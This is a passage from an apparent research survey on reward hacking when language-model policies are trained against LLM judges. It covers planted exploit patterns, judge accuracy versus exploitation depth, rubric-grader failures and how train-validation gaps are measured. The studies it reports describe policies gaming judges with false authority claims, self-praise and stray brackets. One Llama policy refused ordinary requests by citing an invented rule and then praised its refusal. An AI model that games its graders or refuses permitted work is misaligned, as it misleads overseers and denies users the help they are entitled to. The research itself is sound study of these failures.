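The policy never exploited one of the judges, a half-billion-parameter model called xVerify that replies only "correct" or "incorrect". xVerify accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, so even a pattern making up 4% of all answers would have earned only 0.04 rewards a step. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't reveal this resistance, since xVerify scored 98.5% and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge that the policy did exploit scored 98.7%.

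Newer judges are not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening bracket on 85% of problems but almost none of the other patterns on the list. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. The team left Qwen3.8-27B out of the training runs because no pattern could have earned even one reward in five steps.

Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle, at least in the new runs. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original model accepted the same two on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run against the original in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

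### Predictions made in advance

A score that fits finished runs may not predict new ones, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten more before training them.

Six of these runs started from models with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would take off first and a single factor predicted the other. In one run, the policy made a false claim of authority in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. The policy asserted without support that its answer was provably correct only 0.6% of the time, but the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, respectively. The false claim of authority took off first, at step 60, compared with a predicted step 82 and a 90% range of 44 to 153. Exposure correctly predicted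 which pattern would take off first in all six runs. Every onset fell within its predicted range, though always earlier than the central prediction.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might to patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of these runs, while false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

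Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern overtook the first one exploited by step 300. At the start of training, the group average that GRPO subtracts from each score is low, so almost any pattern the judge accepts becomes more common. Once the first pattern fills most of the group, the average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can gain. In every run with a second exploit, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. A second pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it, and in one run the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the outputs.

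All of this evidence comes from one small policy and a list of known patterns. A larger policy may find a flaw that isn't on the list, and exposure can't be calculated for such a flaw. Planting the patterns is also artificial, especially in the main runs, where they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The two-pattern runs are more realistic. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning.

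### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the original model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

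The difference lies in how much one accepted answer is worth. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

In GRPO, when the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. When it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is 0.54. (These figures include a factor of 7/8 that the earlier example left out, which comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) An exploit on a hard prompt is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so it changes the policy a lot, while on an easy prompt several correct answers are rewarded too. In the first ten steps, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the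 hard ones.

Rejection matters as well, because a pattern that the judge accepts only some of the time also collects negative advantages. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, its average advantage is roughly

√(7/8) × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is positive only if f exceeds q. Take a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time. If it accepts 21% of all answers, as on the hard problems, the pattern's average advantage is about +0.90. If it accepts 64% of all answers, as on the easy ones, the average is about −0.08, and training makes the pattern slightly rarer. This would explain why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere on easy problems.

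The same formula shows a weakness in the example with 256 answers a step. If each pattern's average advantage is weighted by how often the policy produces it, the second pattern leads only when the judge accepts fewer than about 7% of all answers. If the judge accepts 20% of all answers, it accepts the second pattern no more often than an average answer, so the pattern gains nothing. The one patched run where exposure gave the wrong prediction was similar. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and answers in general 26% of the time, and the pattern's frequency stayed flat. A score that combines a pattern's frequency with its average advantage ranks exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure, but it also gave the wrong prediction for that run.

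The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### Planted biases and good answers

Lyu and colleagues' patterns replace the answer altogether. Many biases concern features that good and bad answers can share, such as a warm closing line. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such features in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one planted feature. The environment records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus without improving its answers. The rubric judge only approximates true quality, but its scores differed from human ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

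They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of health questions. For each dataset, they planted four biases, one per run, which favoured particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm tone or self-praise. They also measured how strongly each favoured feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value below 1 means that the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

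| Planted bias | Tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Warm tone | VerInstruct | not reported | never |
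| Rigid format | HealthBench | not reported | never |

On each set of tasks, the policy took longer to discover features associated with failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, while one common in bad answers has to overcome the pressure to do the task well. They attribute the policy's failure to find two of the biases to the rarity of the features involved, since instruction-following answers seldom have a warm closing and health answers seldom have a rigid format. That would be consistent with an effect of exposure, but they didn't test it. Six onsets from one model are also limited evidence for a general rule.

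Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rewarded any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase. Rare phrases correlated with correct answers became more common as the policy improved and then held back further progress, while rare phrases correlated with wrong answers died out. A phrase that was already common and correlated with wrong answers caused a collapse. The policy also learned habits associated with the rewarded words. In the run that rewarded "python", it wrote code-like text and made up the output.

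Wang and colleagues treat the discovery of a flaw separately from its exploitation. Once exploitation began, five of the six features became at least 40% more common within 100 steps, but the rigid format spread much more slowly. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained model managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so the format may just have been harder to write.

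The size of the bonus mostly affected how early training found the flaw. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. For the rigid format on VerInstruct, the onset moved only from step 316 to step 262, and the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the bonus.

The policy found self-praise last on both sets of tasks, but self-praise did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. It scored 43.2 after training with a bonus for a warm tone, which the policy found nearly 400 steps sooner than self-praise.

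## How judge quality changes the outcome

Researchers have tried to stop policies from exploiting their judges by using better judges, including ones that have more parameters, give more accurate verdicts, reason before scoring, or see the correct answer. These judges often delayed the exploitation or made it less severe, but training against some of them taught the policy to give answers that also misled the stronger judge meant to check the results.

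### Acceptance without accuracy

Wang trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both had first been trained to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, running each two to four times for at least 150 steps without a KL penalty.

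The judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, including the rise from 0.57 to 0.91 described earlier. Wang measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes its most probable next token. Averaged over runs, accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any combination, and it fell far below its starting level under the weaker judges.

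To test whether the recipe was too short to teach these policies anything, Wang repeated it with correct answers as the reward and tested the results on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy gained 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller one gained 0.022, but its interval ran from −0.015 to 0.059, so it may not have improved. The judges' rewards therefore probably explain why the larger policy didn't improve when trained on them, though the contrast is modest, and Wang scored the judge-trained policies on only 200 problems, where the standard error is about 0.035.

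When the reward came from correct answers, the smaller policy started at 0.33 and scored 0.32 after 150 steps. Since it didn't improve even with that reward, a lack of improvement with a judge isn't evidence against the judge. However, its score fell to 0.09 when it was trained against a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, and a collapse of that kind is evidence against the judge.

### Sharpening

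Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. For the smaller policy, it started at about 0.22 and in most cases peaked between 0.29 and 0.47. This rise may not reflect learning, because during training the policy samples each token at random according to its probabilities instead of decoding greedily, so that its eight answers to a prompt differ.

Suppose a policy picks each answer in a single choice, with a 40% probability of the right answer and the other 60% spread over many wrong ones. Its most probable answer is right, but only 40% of its sampled answers are. If training raises the 40% to 80%, which Wang calls sharpening, sampled accuracy doubles while the most probable answer stays the same.

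To test for sharpening, Wang took policies from step 50 of training and measured their sampled and greedy accuracy on the same held-out problems. Under a rule fixed in advance, a rise counted as sharpening if sampled accuracy had clearly improved, and had clearly improved more than greedy accuracy. The larger policy, trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, gained 0.23 in sampled accuracy and 0.035 in greedy accuracy, and the greedy gain was compatible with zero. Most of the sampled gain came from problems that the policy could already solve greedily, where its sampled accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.79. All four rising combinations that Wang checked met the rule.

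Training accuracy also rose at the same step for both policies trained on correct answers, so an early rise is weak evidence of either learning or exploitation. The rise can also distort the train-validation gap. At the start, the smaller policy scored 0.22 on training problems with sampling and 0.33 on held-out problems with greedy decoding, a difference that mostly reflects the decoding method.

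The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent and usually shorter than those they rejected. In a sample of 220 accepted wrong answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28). These answers were unlike the empty openings in Zhao and colleagues' failed run.

### How deeply the policy exploits the judge

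Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, and then tracked its false-positive rate. The depth of exploitation is the share of the possible increase that has occurred:

depth = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

At a depth of 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, which gives a depth of about 0.8.

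Before training, Wang also measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The table covers the seven judges Wang paired with the smaller policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Depth, steps 101–150 | Policy's held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
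| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.842 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.829 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.759 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The policy generally exploited more accurate judges less deeply. Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the policy also exploited the larger judge less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC also left much of the variation in depth unexplained. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC but ended at depths of 0.82 and 0.67.

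Wang screened eight other measurements on the first eight combinations, looking for a better predictor than AUC, and then used the best one to predict the outcome for three new judges. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while plain AUC ranked all three correctly. A random ranking would get all three right one time in six. The link with AUC may also hold only for off-the-shelf judges, because Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge became both more accurate and easier to exploit.

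Even the best judge in the table became much less useful. By the end, it accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, up from 16%.

### The judge or the gap

Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation of the judge worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. If that is right, the severity depends on the capability gap between the two, and a judge that is good enough today will fail once the policies it grades improve enough.

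One experiment used the smaller Flash Lite as the judge for training a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level, peaked at 72.6%, and then got worse as its reward kept rising. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the same model peaked at 77.3%. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited it sooner. But weakening the judge while keeping the policy fixed lowers the judge's quality both in absolute terms and relative to the policy, so this comparison can't show which mattered.

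Wang tried to separate them by varying the policy as well. This analysis defines the gap as the judge's lead over the policy, which is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's initial accuracy. If the gap controls the timing of exploitation, a larger lead should delay it. In both pairs of judge-policy combinations that Wang had chosen beforehand, exploitation came earlier with the larger lead.

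| Policy and judge | Judge's lead | Steps to a depth of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, judged by Qwen 3 billion | 2.40 | 26 |
| 1.5 billion, judged by Qwen 7 billion | 1.49 | 90 |
| 0.5 billion, judged by Qwen 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 19 |
| 1.5 billion, judged by Qwen 3 billion | 0.99 | 37 |

In each pair, the combination with the better judge lasted longer, even though that judge had the smaller lead. Across all 12 combinations, though, neither the judge's AUC nor its lead was clearly correlated with the time to a depth of 0.3, and Wang couldn't formally distinguish the two explanations.

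Wang's experiments also barely test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is clearly more capable than its judge. Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy, and it solved GSM8K about as well as the policy did (0.585 against 0.61). The policy exploited this judge no sooner than it exploited a judge of its own size. Beyond some gap in capability, a policy might still find flaws in its judge that a weaker policy can't, and experiments with two small policies can't rule that out.

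### Judges that see the correct answer

Comparing an answer with a reference is easier for a judge than solving the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter judge was given reference answers and still accepted empty openings. *Gradient Regularization* reports a similar failure with a much smaller judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given the correct answer to each GSM8K problem and scored the policy's answer from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early, and the policy learned to add stray brackets and invented HTML tags.

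On open-ended tasks, a reference answer can fail for another reason. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The judge compared each predicted line with the one a person had written, and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information. The average score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering.

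Training made the model worse at predicting the real lines. The average log-probability it gave them fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. Two annotators who didn't know which lines were real preferred the generated line 36.5% of the time before training and never after it. The policies had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies, which could cover everything in the real line without sounding like a person. Neither of the judge's two criteria rewarded brevity.

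### Weak and strong graders of a written rubric

A rubric also only partly describes a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met.

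The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak grader agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and was not used in training.

The researchers compared the policy's answers every 25 steps. They called a criterion newly credited if the training grader marked it as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

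exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the policy gains credit for 40 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. This estimate is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections.

Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. The grader's score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Under the strong grader, the two scores rose together. The exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend.

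The high starting rates are hard to interpret because an inconsistent grader can credit a criterion it previously rejected even if the answer hasn't meaningfully changed, and the formula counts that as new credit. The rise during training is therefore more informative than the level. Results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses rubrics written by physicians, also support the evidence from that rise. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316, close to its best score.

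Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak grader with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. This is some evidence that the judge matters more than the gap, and it agrees with Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak grader made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% required several things, and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the grader read something into the answer. In the other 29%, it accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't match the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training.

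On a separate set of answers labeled by human experts, the strong grader and each panel member matched the experts about equally well, scoring around 80 out of 100, while the weak grader scored about 75. Some of the exploitation measured under the strong grader may therefore be error by the panel. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### A correct grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

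The judges without the rubric rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7. After training, the model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02, and its answers became 2.8 times as long.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to checks for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of checks for errors or unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

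The gap between score and quality therefore has two parts:

grader's score − true quality
= (grader's score − score from applying the rubric correctly)
+ (score from applying the rubric correctly − true quality)

A stronger grader directly reduces only grading mistakes, but it still helped overall. In a comparison across all four runs, the overall rating fell by 0.95 with the stronger grader instead of 2.26 on medical prompts, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science prompts. But a grader that made no mistakes would still have rewarded long answers that covered every listed point.

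The size of the drop in quality is less certain. When judging without a rubric, the judges had instructions to score conciseness and relevance separately and to pay special attention to false claims, which were the same things the rubrics had left out. The researchers also didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the disagreement.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons step by step before scoring an answer should be harder to mislead than one that scores it immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like Gao and colleagues'. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong grader. It gave answers to general requests a score from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000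 of these scores.

Some of the small judges learned to predict the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then learned to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters each against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained against a direct-scoring judge ended with high scores from that judge and poor scores from the gold judge. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later. Adding a KL penalty, at any of four strengths, didn't prevent the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly to a high level.

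The most successful policy, a Llama model, refused ordinary requests by citing an invented rule against them and then praised its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold judge gave these answers high marks even though its instructions included a warning about answers written to manipulate the score, and further changes to the instructions didn't help.

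Other judges failed too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a related trick. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge.

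In this experiment, the gap between the training judge and the gold judge was small, but the gap between the training judge and the truth was very large. A developer relying on the gold judge alone would have concluded that the training had worked.

### What a static test misses

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with the gold judge's on a fixed set of answers. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement.

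| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's rating of the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, direct scoring | 87.8 | low |
| 14 billion, direct scoring with a rubric | 89.7 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | high |
| 8 billion, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | high |

Agreement doesn't predict whether training against a judge succeeds. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to exploitation, while training against a judge with lower agreement and less than a third as many parameters led to high gold ratings. Those high ratings came at least partly from manipulation, so none of these figures is enough to conclude that a judge was safe to train against.

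A judge can be right about nearly every answer in a fixed test set and still have a flaw that only a trained policy will trigger often. Static accuracy can still help a developer reject a bad judge, since Wang's AUC figures tracked the depth of exploitation among off-the-shelf judges. But a good result is weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when a policy is trained against it.

The reasoning judges did well by the gold judge's standards only if they had imitated its reasoning. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that detailed supervision of the reasoning matters. But imitation may also have passed on the gold judge's blind spots, so that tricks that worked on the small judge would work on the gold judge too. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and similar tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the judges. More reasoning also helped. An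 8-billion-parameter judge trained to reason for about 43 tokens led to more severe exploitation than versions that used about 200 or 980.

### Errors that transfer between judges

A second judge can reveal exploitation of the first only if it makes different mistakes. Zhou tested this by giving wrong answers from the self-play policy described earlier to judges that had taken no part in training.

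| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| 4-billion Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy never received a reward from the Llama or Gemma judge, but its errors became more convincing to both. A rule that required judges from all three families to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92), so shared errors account for the difference. The larger problem is that each judge separately accepted most of the wrong answers. These rates may not apply to stronger policies, since Zhou had kept this one's accuracy low.

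Wang found less transfer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama judge rescored wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion judge hardly affected it, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. A negative depth means that it accepted a smaller share of these answers than of the wrong answers from before training. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it more, with depths between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers in the 7-billion judge's set were correct and the answer checker had misread them.

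A possible explanation is that a weak judge has flaws that other judges don't share, while an answer that fools a strong judge has to be more generally convincing. Wang's reading of the answers gives this little support, since simple arithmetic errors were about as common under all three Qwen judges. But if the pattern is real, a second judge is least useful to a developer who has already chosen a strong first one.

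### Whether any fixed judge would hold up

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, hypothesise that strong optimisation will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training process prevents it. In every setup they tried, a single policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. Policies also did this to some degree in all 12 of Wang's combinations and with every direct-scoring judge in Liu and colleagues' study.

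Some results point the other way. The exploitation rate did not grow when Mahmoud and colleagues used their strong grader. No policy exploited one of Lyu and colleagues' judges, because that judge almost never accepted the patterns the policies produced.

These runs were short, however. Lyu and colleagues' lasted 300 steps and Mahmoud and colleagues' fewer than 500, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies trained for at least 700 steps before their gold ratings rose sharply. Results for GPT-OSS-120B were also mixed. It withstood direct training as a grader of medical and science rubrics, but as the gold judge for general requests, it gave high marks to a policy trained only against a much smaller model. The tasks differed, so these results don't contradict each other, but they do show that a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

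The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that a judge withstood optimisation only because the optimisation was too weak. The evidence for it is clearest when the judge's instructions are at fault. A more intelligent judge would apply Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics more accurately, but the rubrics would still give most of their weight to what an answer includes.

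## How the gap between training and held-out prompts is measured

A train-validation gap is the difference between the average score on training prompts and the average score on held-out prompts. It reflects only what the policy memorised if nothing else differs between the two measurements, but other differences are common. The researchers may have sampled the answers differently, or chosen a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) because its results looked good. One set of prompts may be easier, or the held-out prompts may have appeared in the data the model was trained on before fine-tuning.

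### The procedure

A clean measurement takes six steps.

1. Collect the prompts and remove duplicates, including reworded copies.
2. Split the rest at random into training, validation and test prompts. If several questions share a passage or a template, keep them on the same side.
3. Score the starting policy on all three sets.
4. Train on the training prompts only.
5. Choose one checkpoint, either at a step fixed in advance or by its validation score.
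6. Score that checkpoint on the training and test prompts, with the same scorer, prompt template, sampling settings and number of answers per prompt.

Step 3 matters because even a random split can put easier prompts on one side. If the starting policy scores 0.42 on the training prompts and 0.40 on the test prompts, 0.02 of any later gap existed before training.

A coding agent needs the same computing resources on training and held-out prompts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure alone can shift scores by more than the few points that separate leading models.

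### Temperature and the choice of checkpoint

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The rewards in a training log usually come from responses sampled at a temperature near 1, while test scores often come from greedy decoding, as in Wang's experiments.

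Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much the decoding temperature can change a score. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, its accuracy is 2/3. With greedy decoding, it correctly answers every question where that probability exceeds 1/2, which is three quarters of them. The scores differ by about eight points even though the model and the questions are the same.

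A researcher who sampled on training prompts and decoded greedily on held-out ones would therefore measure a gap of −8 points when the true gap is zero. As the policy sharpens, the measured gap rises towards zero even if the policy memorises nothing, which on a plot looks like the start of overfitting.

Picking the checkpoint with the best validation score, by contrast, makes the gap look too small. Suppose a policy's true accuracy is flat over 20 checkpoints, and random variation in its answers shifts each validation score by about 0.025, a plausible figure for 265 prompts with one answer each. The highest of the 20 scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 0.047 on average, so the gap at that checkpoint will look nearly five percentage points too small. The separate test set in step 2 is meant to prevent this, because a checkpoint that scored high by chance on the validation prompts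 is no more likely than the others to do so on the test prompts.

### How many prompts it takes

Even a clean comparison is noisy, because each set is only a sample of the problems that could have been in it. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error of an accuracy p on n prompts is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 prompts and an accuracy of 0.6 this is 0.035, so the 95% interval extends about seven points either side. A gap carries the error of both sets:

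standard error of the gap = √(training standard error² + held-out standard error²)

With 200 prompts in each set, that comes to 0.049. A policy with no true gap would then show a measured gap of at least five points, in either direction, about three times in ten.

To find a gap of size δ, a researcher needs in each set

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (training variance + held-out variance) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. At an accuracy of 0.6, each variance is 0.24, so detecting a gap of two points requires about 9,400 prompts in each set. The two sets together would need more than the 12,500 problems in MATH. Detecting a gap of five points requires about 1,500 prompts per set, and ten points about 380.

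Sampling more answers per prompt reduces variance only up to a point. Miller splits the variance into a part due to which questions are in the set and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. Extra answers shrink only the second part. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides its theoretical limit on the RLVR gap similarly.

Counting repeated answers as independent overstates this benefit. For example, if a policy answers each of 200 prompts eight times, and its chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, treating the 1,600 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.0125. The correct method is to average the eight answers to each prompt and treat the 200 averages as the data, which gives 0.023. Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language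 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Treating related questions as independent can also make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

The next table shows how many prompts are needed to detect a two-point gap, given the same spread of difficulty. Two rows show the number needed after subtracting the starting policy's score on each prompt, assuming that the policy's chances of success before and after training correlate at 0.9.

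| Measurement | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|
| One answer per prompt | 9,800 |
| One answer per prompt, starting score subtracted | 13,700 |
| Eight answers per prompt | 4,100 |
| Eight answers per prompt, starting score subtracted | 2,300 |

Subtracting the starting score removes differences in difficulty but adds the randomness of a second set of answers. With one answer per prompt, the subtraction makes the estimate worse.

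Comparing two policies takes fewer prompts than measuring a train-validation gap, because both policies can answer the same prompts and the difficulty of each prompt partly cancels, whereas the training and validation sets contain different prompts. In Miller's example, where the two policies' scores correlate at 0.5 and answer noise is zero, detecting a three-point difference takes about 730 questions. (Miller gives 969, but the stated assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not 1/9.)

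### A gap in a program-verification run

Dafny is a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets a written specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks and held out 265. Code that the verifier proved correct received a reward of 1, code that only compiled received 0.1, and anything else received 0. The validation reward before training was 0.022.

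| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 430, best validation reward | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.01 |
| Step 500, end of training | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.21 |

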